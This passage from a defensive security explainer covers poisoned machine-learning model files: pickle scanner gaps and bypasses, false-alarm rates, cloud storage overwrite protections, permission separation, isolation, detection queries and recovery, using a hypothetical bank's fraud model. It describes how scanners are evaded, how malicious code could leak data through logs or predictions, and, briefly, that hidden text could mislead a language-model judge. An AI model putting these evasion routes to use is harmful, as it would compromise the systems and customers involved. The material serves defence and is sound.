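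Scanners can also misidentify a file's type. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) describes how PickleScan relied on a file's extension and read the file the wrong way, while the loader could still open it. PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed this too.

Python's own tools process some pickle files differently. Applegate and Kellas built PickleFuzzer to generate random pickle programs and run each one through Python 3.13.0's two loaders and its disassembler. It found 14 differences, all within the first ten minutes of a test run. In four of them, the disassembler reported an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. Scanners that depend on the disassembler can therefore fail on a file that still runs.

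A researcher who spent 60 hours looking for differences by hand also found 14, ten of which were the same. Each method missed four that the other found, so more probably remain.

#### Scans that return no result

If a scanner stops with an error, the software that runs it may wrongly treat the file as safe. When Applegate and Kellas gave PickleScan a malicious file that caused a disassembler error, the scanner printed the error, then a summary listing zero infected files. A promotion pipeline that read only that number would have let the file through. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) describes a similar failure in PickleScan versions up to 0.0.30, which stopped on certain damaged archives without examining their contents.

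*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often scanners return any verdict. The eBay researchers built 170 artificial files and grouped renamed copies together, which left 135 distinct models known to be malicious or harmless and ten deliberately damaged ones. The table covers the 135 models.

| Scanner | Malicious models flagged | Harmless models flagged | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
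| ModelScan 0.8.6 | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |
| Fickling 0.1.12 | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.52 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |

ModelScan gave no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious models. It was right every time it did give one, so it would still get a perfect score on the usual accuracy measures. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, flagged all 48 of those malicious models. It also flagged all 20 harmless models that ModelScan couldn't finish, so its alerts didn't help separate those malicious models from the harmless ones.

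Lan and colleagues chose the mix of files to expose differences between scanners, so these rates don't predict results in a company's registry. But they show why a pipeline needs a rule for unfinished scans. ModelAudit's standalone pickle scanner reports whether a scan was complete, was inconclusive or ended in an error, and it labels a file clean only after a complete scan with no findings. The bank should apply the same rule to any scanner it uses and hold back version 8 until the scan produces a verdict.

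Missing results are common on public hubs as well. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,125 files from popular Hugging Face repositories that might contain pickle data. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 1,266 of them, and 685 of those did use pickle. The researchers inspected the 685 by hand and found nothing malicious. Still, a company that copies a model from the hub can't assume that someone has scanned it.

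### Which versions were tested, and what changed?

| Study | Scanners tested | Fixes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, August 2025 | PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, and the online scanners of Hugging Face and Protect AI | Protect AI updated its online scanner for some of the findings |
| Applegate and Kellas, May 2026 | PickleScan, version not stated, with the pickle tools in Python 3.13.0 | Python's developers fixed three of the four differences that could hide an attack, and one remained open |
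| Lan and colleagues, August 2026 | ModelScan 0.8.6, ModelAudit 0.2.52, Fickling 0.1.12 | None |
| Qin and colleagues, October 2026 | ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, in the latest versions at the time | None |

Liu and colleagues also reported some of the loading routes to the libraries' developers. The Keras team closed one in version 3.9.0. NVIDIA closed one in its NeMo library but postponed a decision on another for a year, because a fix would have made the software unusable. The TorchServe team considered its route an intended feature. Scanners therefore have to cover formats that the libraries will continue to load.

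Newer scanners still have gaps. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested them on 25 attacks based on the 2025 study, of which 15 varied the function and 10 varied the route to the pickle data.

| Scanner | Function attacks caught | Route attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 7 of 15 | 2 of 10 |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 10 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 10 |
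| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 14 of 15 | 5 of 10 |

The function results look better than those of Pradhan and colleagues partly because these 15 include some of the best-known dangerous functions. The other column is more worrying because a longer list of dangerous functions can't help a scanner that never reaches the pickle data.

### How false alarms affect a large registry

One cause of false alarms is getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it, but some popular image models need it to load. Qin and colleagues looked at 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found them all harmless, though ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had flagged every one.

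Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, which examines how a file uses a function. It lets the machine learning library find the pickle data, then intercepts it before anything runs. DITTO simulates the instructions without making the risky calls, and a language model assesses whether the recorded steps look like the ordinary rebuilding of a model. The researchers compared DITTO with the three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

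| Scanner | Scans completed | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only completed scans, so PickleScan's 0% leaves out seven malicious files it couldn't scan. The comparison also favours DITTO somewhat, because its developers took most of the test files from their own study of where other scanners fail.

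DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, it missed 24 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, which is too little evidence to rely on.

A low false alarm rate matters because poisoned models are rare. Suppose the bank's registry has 5,000 model versions, five of them poisoned. A scanner catches four of the five, and an engineer needs half an hour to investigate each alert. These numbers are invented, but the three false alarm rates in the table are close to those of DITTO, ModelScan and PickleScan.

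| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real detections | Share of alerts that are real | Time to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 35 | 4 | 10% | 20 hours |
| 5% | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 127 hours |
| 30% | About 1,500 | 4 | 0.3% | About 750 hours |

If *p* is the share of versions that are poisoned, *s* the share of poisoned versions that the scanner catches and *f* the share of clean versions it flags, the chance that an alert is real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, most alerts are false even if the scanner catches every poisoned model.

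Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 public models, 565 of which were flagged by at least one scanner. Manual checks confirmed that eight of the 565 (1.4%) were malicious.

Unlike a public hub, the bank knows what its own models should contain. It retrains fraud-scorer every night, but each new file should reference nearly the same functions. An engineer could review those functions once and have the pipeline raise an alert only when a new version references others. This would remove most repeated false alarms, though it would miss an attack that used only the reviewed functions. If the bank instead stopped scanning fraud-scorer because of past false alarms, it would miss the next real attack on that model.

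### When the scan happens

A scan result applies only to the bytes the scanner read. Like Monday's approval, Monday's clean scan of version 7 doesn't cover the file the attacker uploaded on Tuesday, however good the scanner is.

A scan result stays useful only if the bank ties it to a digest and each serving pod checks that digest when it loads the model. Lan and colleagues recorded the SHA-256 digest of every file before scanning it, so anyone can tell which contents a result describes. The bank should compute the digest and run the scan on the same private copy, so nobody can swap the file between the two steps.

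A nightly scan of the whole bucket might have caught Tuesday's file before the new pod loaded it, but only if the scanner could detect the attack. Scanning at every pod start has the same weakness and can take longer. In tests by Lan and colleagues, ModelScan took a median of 14.3 seconds per file and ModelAudit took about one second.

Repeated scans are still worthwhile because scanners improve. An unchanged file that passed PickleScan 0.0.30 might fail 0.0.31. If the bank stores the scanner's version with each result, it can respond to an important scanner update by rescanning the model versions still in use.

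### What scanning can still add

Scanning is most useful before the bank approves a file. If an attacker controls the nightly training job, signing won't stop a poisoned version 8, but a scan might catch the malicious code before the release job signs it. The scan has to run before the evaluation job loads the model.

The same applies to a language model the bank copies from a public hub. Scanning may also help after a break-in if the bank kept no digests of its older versions, though a clean result wouldn't prove that those versions were intact.

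For its most important models, the bank could add a dynamic scan, which loads each model in a test environment and monitors what it does. ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection, and checks them for harmful sequences. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models and took a median of 12.3 seconds per model in a larger scan. But it flagged only 47 of 84 malicious models. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, for example only printing a message, and others needed software that the test machine lacked.

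ModelShield also found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face. One gave its creator remote control of the machine that loaded it. It was downloaded 108 times over three days before ModelShield flagged it. ModelScan caught 12 of the 41, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Because ModelShield found all 41, the comparison leaves out any it missed. In the sample of 10,000 models, it caught only five of the eight malicious ones. Code that waits for a certain date or input may do nothing during the test, which is one reason Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

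Neither kind of scan is designed to find altered weights. If an attacker changed only fraud-scorer's weights, model.pkl would name the same functions as before and make no unusual requests when loaded, so both scans would probably pass it.

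## How far do permissions, isolation and monitoring limit the attack?

Tuesday's attack depended on write access to the folder that holds version 7 of fraud-scorer. Without that access, the stolen account could not have changed the file, and there would have been nothing for a digest check or a scanner to find. But some job has to write models, and an attacker who takes over that job gets its permissions. The bank therefore also has to limit what harmful code can do, detect changes and be able to undo them.

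### Separating the rights

Putting a model into production takes four rights: writing files to the artifact store, registering a version, moving an alias and deploying (changing the configuration that determines what the serving pods run). No account should hold all four. The bank could keep its production models in a bucket of their own and divide the rights like this:

| Identity | Training bucket | Production bucket | Registry | Deployment configuration |
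|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Read and write | None | Read | None |
| Training job | Read and write | None | Read | None |
| Release job | Read | Add new files | Register versions | None |
| Approving engineer | Read | Read | Move the "production" alias | None |
| Deployment job | None | None | Read | Change |
| Serving pods | None | Read fraud-scorer's files | Read | None |

An attacker with a data scientist's stolen credentials could no longer reach the files that production loads. A contractor who got code into the nightly training job through a shared temporary directory couldn't use that job to overwrite version 7. Someone with the approving engineer's password could move "production" back to version 5, but couldn't supply a harmful file.

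Other routes would stay open. The training job could still produce a poisoned model, which the release job would copy to the production bucket and register as version 8, so the bank has to check each model before copying it. An attacker who controlled the release job could also add a version 8, though somebody else would have to promote it. An administrator of the cloud account can usually grant themselves any permission they lack.

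MLflow makes it harder to separate permission to register a version from permission to move an alias, because its EDIT permission covers both. Keeping the approved digest in the deployment configuration would compensate for this. The MLflow server's storage credentials are another weak point, so the release job should upload directly to the production bucket, and the server should have only read access to it.

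Teams may also underestimate the risk of letting people deploy new models. JFrog found that uploading a new model to a serving platform almost always requires fewer privileges than editing an existing one. Since a model can contain code, anyone who can deploy an experimental model can run a program on the serving platform, even if they can't change fraud-scorer.

Hawkins recommends giving staff a separate account for machine learning systems, setting expiry dates on access tokens and restricting the network addresses that can reach the model storage. An address restriction would stop an attacker who found the bank's keys online and tried them from home, but not one working from a data scientist's computer. Hawkins also recommends multi-factor authentication, but this alone may not stop device code phishing, because the victim completes the genuine sign-in for the attacker.

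### Refusing an overwrite or keeping the old file

Several cloud storage settings preserve Monday's file but don't stop Tuesday's upload. They help the bank recover but don't keep the attacker's code from running.

With versioning turned on, Amazon's S3 keeps the old file when someone uploads a new one under the same name. S3 calls these copies object versions, which are unrelated to registered versions such as version 7. According to AWS's *Retrieving object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, a simple request returns the current copy, and a program has to give a version ID to get any other. A pod that asks for model.pkl by its address alone would therefore load Tuesday's file, even though Monday's was still in the bucket.

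S3 Object Lock has the same gap. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes it as write-once storage, but the lock applies to one stored copy, not to the file's name. In AWS's example, a file is 15 days into a 30-day lock when someone uploads another file under the same name. The upload succeeds, and the older copy stays locked for its remaining 15 days.

The table shows how several storage settings would affect Tuesday's upload, assuming the attacker can write files but has no other special rights.

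| Setting | Upload under the existing name | What Wednesday's pod gets | Monday's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 without versioning | Succeeds | Tuesday's file | Lost |
| S3 versioning | Succeeds | Tuesday's file | Kept |
| S3 Object Lock | Succeeds | Tuesday's file | Kept and locked for a set period |
| S3 with compulsory "new names only" uploads | Fails | Monday's file | Still current |
| Azure version-level policy | Succeeds | Tuesday's file | Kept |
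| Azure container-level policy | Fails | Monday's file | Still current |
| Google Cloud retention policy, versioning off | Fails during the retention period | Monday's file | Still current |
| Google Cloud retention policy, versioning on | Probably succeeds | Probably Tuesday's file | Kept |

#### Making S3 refuse the upload

S3 can reject overwrites through conditional writes. If an uploader includes the If-None-Match condition, the upload fails when the name is already in use (AWS, *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes*). An attacker would leave the condition out, so the bank has to require it in the bucket's policy. S3 has supported this requirement since November 2024 (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations*, 2024).

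The policy needs care in several places:

- S3 checks only the current copy. If someone deletes model.pkl from a versioned bucket, the name counts as free and the next upload succeeds. An account that adds models should therefore have no right to delete them.
- A second condition, If-Match, allows an overwrite if the uploader supplies the current file's ETag. This prevents colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but an attacker who can read the file can look up its ETag.
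- One of AWS's sample policies only grants a user conditional uploads. If the user already has unrestricted write access from another policy, that access remains, so the bank needs a rule that explicitly denies uploads without the condition.

According to AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*, S3's copy command stops working for a bucket with such a policy. The release job would have to download each model from the training bucket and upload it again. This is slower, but the job could compute the model's digests during the transfer.

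None of this would have stopped the attacker in Hawkins's SageMaker scenario, whose credentials had full access to S3. With that access, the attacker could remove the rule from the bucket's policy before uploading. They could also delete files locked in Object Lock's governance mode, which specially authorized users can override. In the stricter compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete a locked copy early without closing the whole AWS account. Compliance mode would have prevented the attacker from deleting Monday's file, but the next pod would still have loaded Tuesday's.

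#### Similar names on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure has two types of write-once policy. Under a container-level policy, users can add new files but can't overwrite existing ones, even after the retention period ends (Microsoft, *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*). Files can be deleted after that period, so an attacker with delete rights could presumably remove model.pkl and upload a replacement. An unlocked policy gives no protection against deletion. Under a version-level policy, an overwrite succeeds and Azure keeps the old file as a previous version (Microsoft, *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*).

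On Google Cloud, a retention policy stops anyone from replacing a file until it reaches an age the team sets, up to 100 years. If the team also turns on versioning, a protected file can still become "noncurrent", so people no longer get it by default. Turning on versioning as an extra precaution could therefore weaken the protection against overwrites.

A bucket that blocks all overwrites still accepts new files. An attacker with permission to add files could put a poisoned model in a new folder, but would need registry rights to register it as version 8. They could also add a file to version 7's folder, so the signature check still has to reject files that aren't in the manifest.

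A loader could also request each file by its version ID, which would get Monday's copy even after Tuesday's upload. But MLflow stores one address for a registered version's whole folder, so the bank would have to store an ID for every file and write its own download code. Checking a digest takes similar effort and works on any storage service.

### Limiting the damage once code runs

If Tuesday's file loads anyway, its code gets the model server's access, so the bank should give the server as little access as possible. Fraud-scorer's pods only need to read one model, so they shouldn't be able to write to a bucket, read other models or change the registry.

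Blocking outbound connections limits the attack more. In both of Hawkins's poisoning scenarios, the code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the serving machine out to the attacker. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), SageMaker's containers can reach the internet by default. If a team turns on network isolation, the containers can't make outbound calls to any service and get no AWS credentials from SageMaker, which still downloads the model outside the container. A reverse shell would presumably fail under this setting, and the code would have no cloud role credentials to steal.

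However, isolation would break a service that needs to connect to other systems. If fraud-scorer looks up a customer's earlier payments in a database, its pods need that connection, and harmful code in the same process can use it too. A team can instead allow selected connections through a private network, but AWS warns that this takes more work and that the team may misconfigure the network.

The code can still see every payment the bank sends to the model, and isolation doesn't block every way to send data out. According to AWS, SageMaker's internal processes still collect the container's logs, so the code could write card details into a log that more people can read. It could also change the model's answers. It might encode stolen data in a series of approvals and refusals, for someone who can submit payments and see the results.

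Removing secrets from environment variables reduces what harmful code can collect at once. Hawkins advises teams to fetch notebook credentials from a secret manager, a service that stores passwords and provides them on request. This works well against someone who only reads the notebook, but harmful code inside the model server can request the same password the server does. Credentials that expire after an hour limit how long a stolen copy works, but code that is still running can keep requesting new ones.

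A sandbox keeps the code away from the rest of the machine. A container gives some of this protection, as in JFrog's KServe test, but containers on the same machine share its operating system kernel. JFrog points out that a kernel flaw that gives a local program full control, such as CVE-2022-0185, also lets the program escape its container. The bank could run fraud-scorer in a virtual machine with its own kernel, which would be somewhat slower and more expensive. It could also keep less trusted models on separate machines.

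| Measure | What it limits | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving role that can read one model | Changes to the bucket, the registry and other models | Fraud-scorer itself and the payments it receives |
| No outbound connections | Reverse shells and direct theft of data | Payments in memory, predictions and logs |
| No long-lived secrets | Later use of stolen passwords | Anything the running server may request |
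| Sandbox | Access to other services on the machine | Everything inside the sandbox |

These limits suit a serving pod better than the nightly training job. SageMaker can isolate training containers too, but an isolated job couldn't report its results to MLflow while it runs. SageMaker would still upload whatever the container produced, so code inside the job could poison the next model even without network access.

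### IBM's detection queries

Before 2025, companies had few public examples of how to monitor a model registry. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson noted a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of MLOps platforms. Hawkins later published queries for detecting the attacks on SageMaker and Azure ML.

The SageMaker query searches CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls to its services. It reports any identity and network address that together performed all of these actions within 24 hours:

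1. List the registered models (ListModels).
2. View one model's record (DescribeModel).
3. Check whether a bucket has versioning (GetBucketVersioning).
4. Download a file from S3 (GetObject).
5. Upload a file to S3 (PutObject).

A companion query for model theft leaves out the upload. Both queries depend on records of individual downloads and uploads, which CloudTrail doesn't keep unless the customer turns on this logging.

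On Azure, Hawkins takes uploads and downloads from the StorageBlobLogs table, views of models from AmlModelsEvent, and views of datastores (records of where Azure ML keeps its files) from AmlDataStoreEvent. The query matches these events by subscription (Azure's unit for billing) and resource group (its unit for organizing related resources). Its results list the user account, the replaced files, the model and the datastore. If many people share a resource group, matching only by subscription and resource group might link one person's views to another person's upload.

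Hawkins offers much less for MLflow, with only three search terms for the server's logs, and these require the team to turn on more detailed logging first. One term finds "MLOKit", the name of the attack tool and a name an attacker can change. The other two find searches for models and downloads of their files, and none of the three is meant to find uploads.

#### False alarms and missed attacks

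In Hawkins's demonstration, each query finds the attack, but Hawkins doesn't measure false alarms. These are likely because data scientists look up models, download them, improve them and upload the results as part of their job. The table shows the results of applying the SageMaker query to some ordinary and hostile behaviour.

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| An attacker performs all five actions in one afternoon | Correct alert |
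| A data scientist updates a model with a tool that also checks bucket versioning | False alarm |
| An attacker studies the models on Monday and uploads a file 25 hours after the last of the other steps | No alert |
| An attacker views the registry with one stolen account and uploads with another | No alert |
| An attacker who already knows the right folder only uploads the file | No alert |

The bank could lengthen the window to a week to catch the patient attacker in the third row, but the query would also match more normal work. Dropping the requirement for a single identity would produce a match on nearly every busy day. Requiring a call that checks bucket versioning probably removes some false alarms, since many data scientists' tools may never make that call, but the query then misses any attacker whose tool skips it.

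With separate rights, the rule can be simpler. If only the release job should write to the production bucket, one upload by any other identity is enough to trigger an alert, with no time window or list of accompanying steps. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends this kind of rule for the registry, alerting whenever an account other than the authorized release system adds a model or changes a tag. The bank could also raise an alert when an approved file gets a second stored copy, because nobody should overwrite version 7 after its approval.

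These rules miss an attacker who has taken over the release job and adds version 8 in the usual way. For such cases, the same position paper recommends watching the serving machines for unexpected writes to model files and for changes to settings that control which model or library the server loads. The paper doesn't test how often these alerts would fire during normal operation.

### Recovery after a suspected change

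On Thursday, an engineer notices that the modification date on model.pkl is Tuesday, which is after the file was approved. The bank doesn't yet know whether the file is harmful, but it should act as if the file has already run.

To stop systems from loading the model, the bank should pause retraining, testing and promotion, and block write access for the accounts that could have made the change. If the bucket has versioning, an ordinary delete quickly stops new loads. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains that S3 puts a delete marker on top of the file, and later requests get a "not found" error. The stored copies remain as evidence. The bank has to block write access before deleting the file, because a delete marker also frees the name for a new upload.

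New pods will then fail to start, and old ones may still be running the attacker's code. Before deleting the old pods, the engineers should cut them off from the network and copy their memory and logs. Meanwhile the bank needs another way to check payments, such as fixed rules on a system that never loaded the model.

The engineers should compute a digest of every file in version 7's folder, without loading any of the files, and compare these with the digests recorded at approval. If the bank recorded none, it can use older stored copies for comparison, but only a copy from before the break-in can be trusted. The engineers should also check every other model that the suspect accounts could write to, including version 6, before anyone rolls back to it.

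The storage lock protects Monday's copy only until the lock expires. If the bank locks each file for 30 days and discovers the change after 45, an attacker with delete rights may already have removed that copy.

The bank has to stop the affected processes first, or the code could read the new credentials as well. It should then replace every password and key that the code could have read wherever the file was loaded. That includes credentials on the serving pods, in the evaluation job and on any data scientist's laptop where someone opened version 7, as well as the training job's login to MLflow. The bank also has to replace the credentials that the attacker used for the upload.

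The engineers should create new machines and containers from clean images instead of trying to remove the attacker's code from the old ones. They can then restore the approved files to a new folder and register them as a new version. If no trusted copy exists, they have to train the model again from reviewed code and checked data, without starting from version 7. Any model that the nightly job produced after loading the changed file should stay out of production, even if a scan finds nothing in it.

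Object Lock can complicate the cleanup. If the bucket automatically locks every new file in compliance mode, it will have locked Tuesday's file too, and nobody can delete it until the retention period ends. The bank would have to deny all its loading jobs access to the old folder instead.
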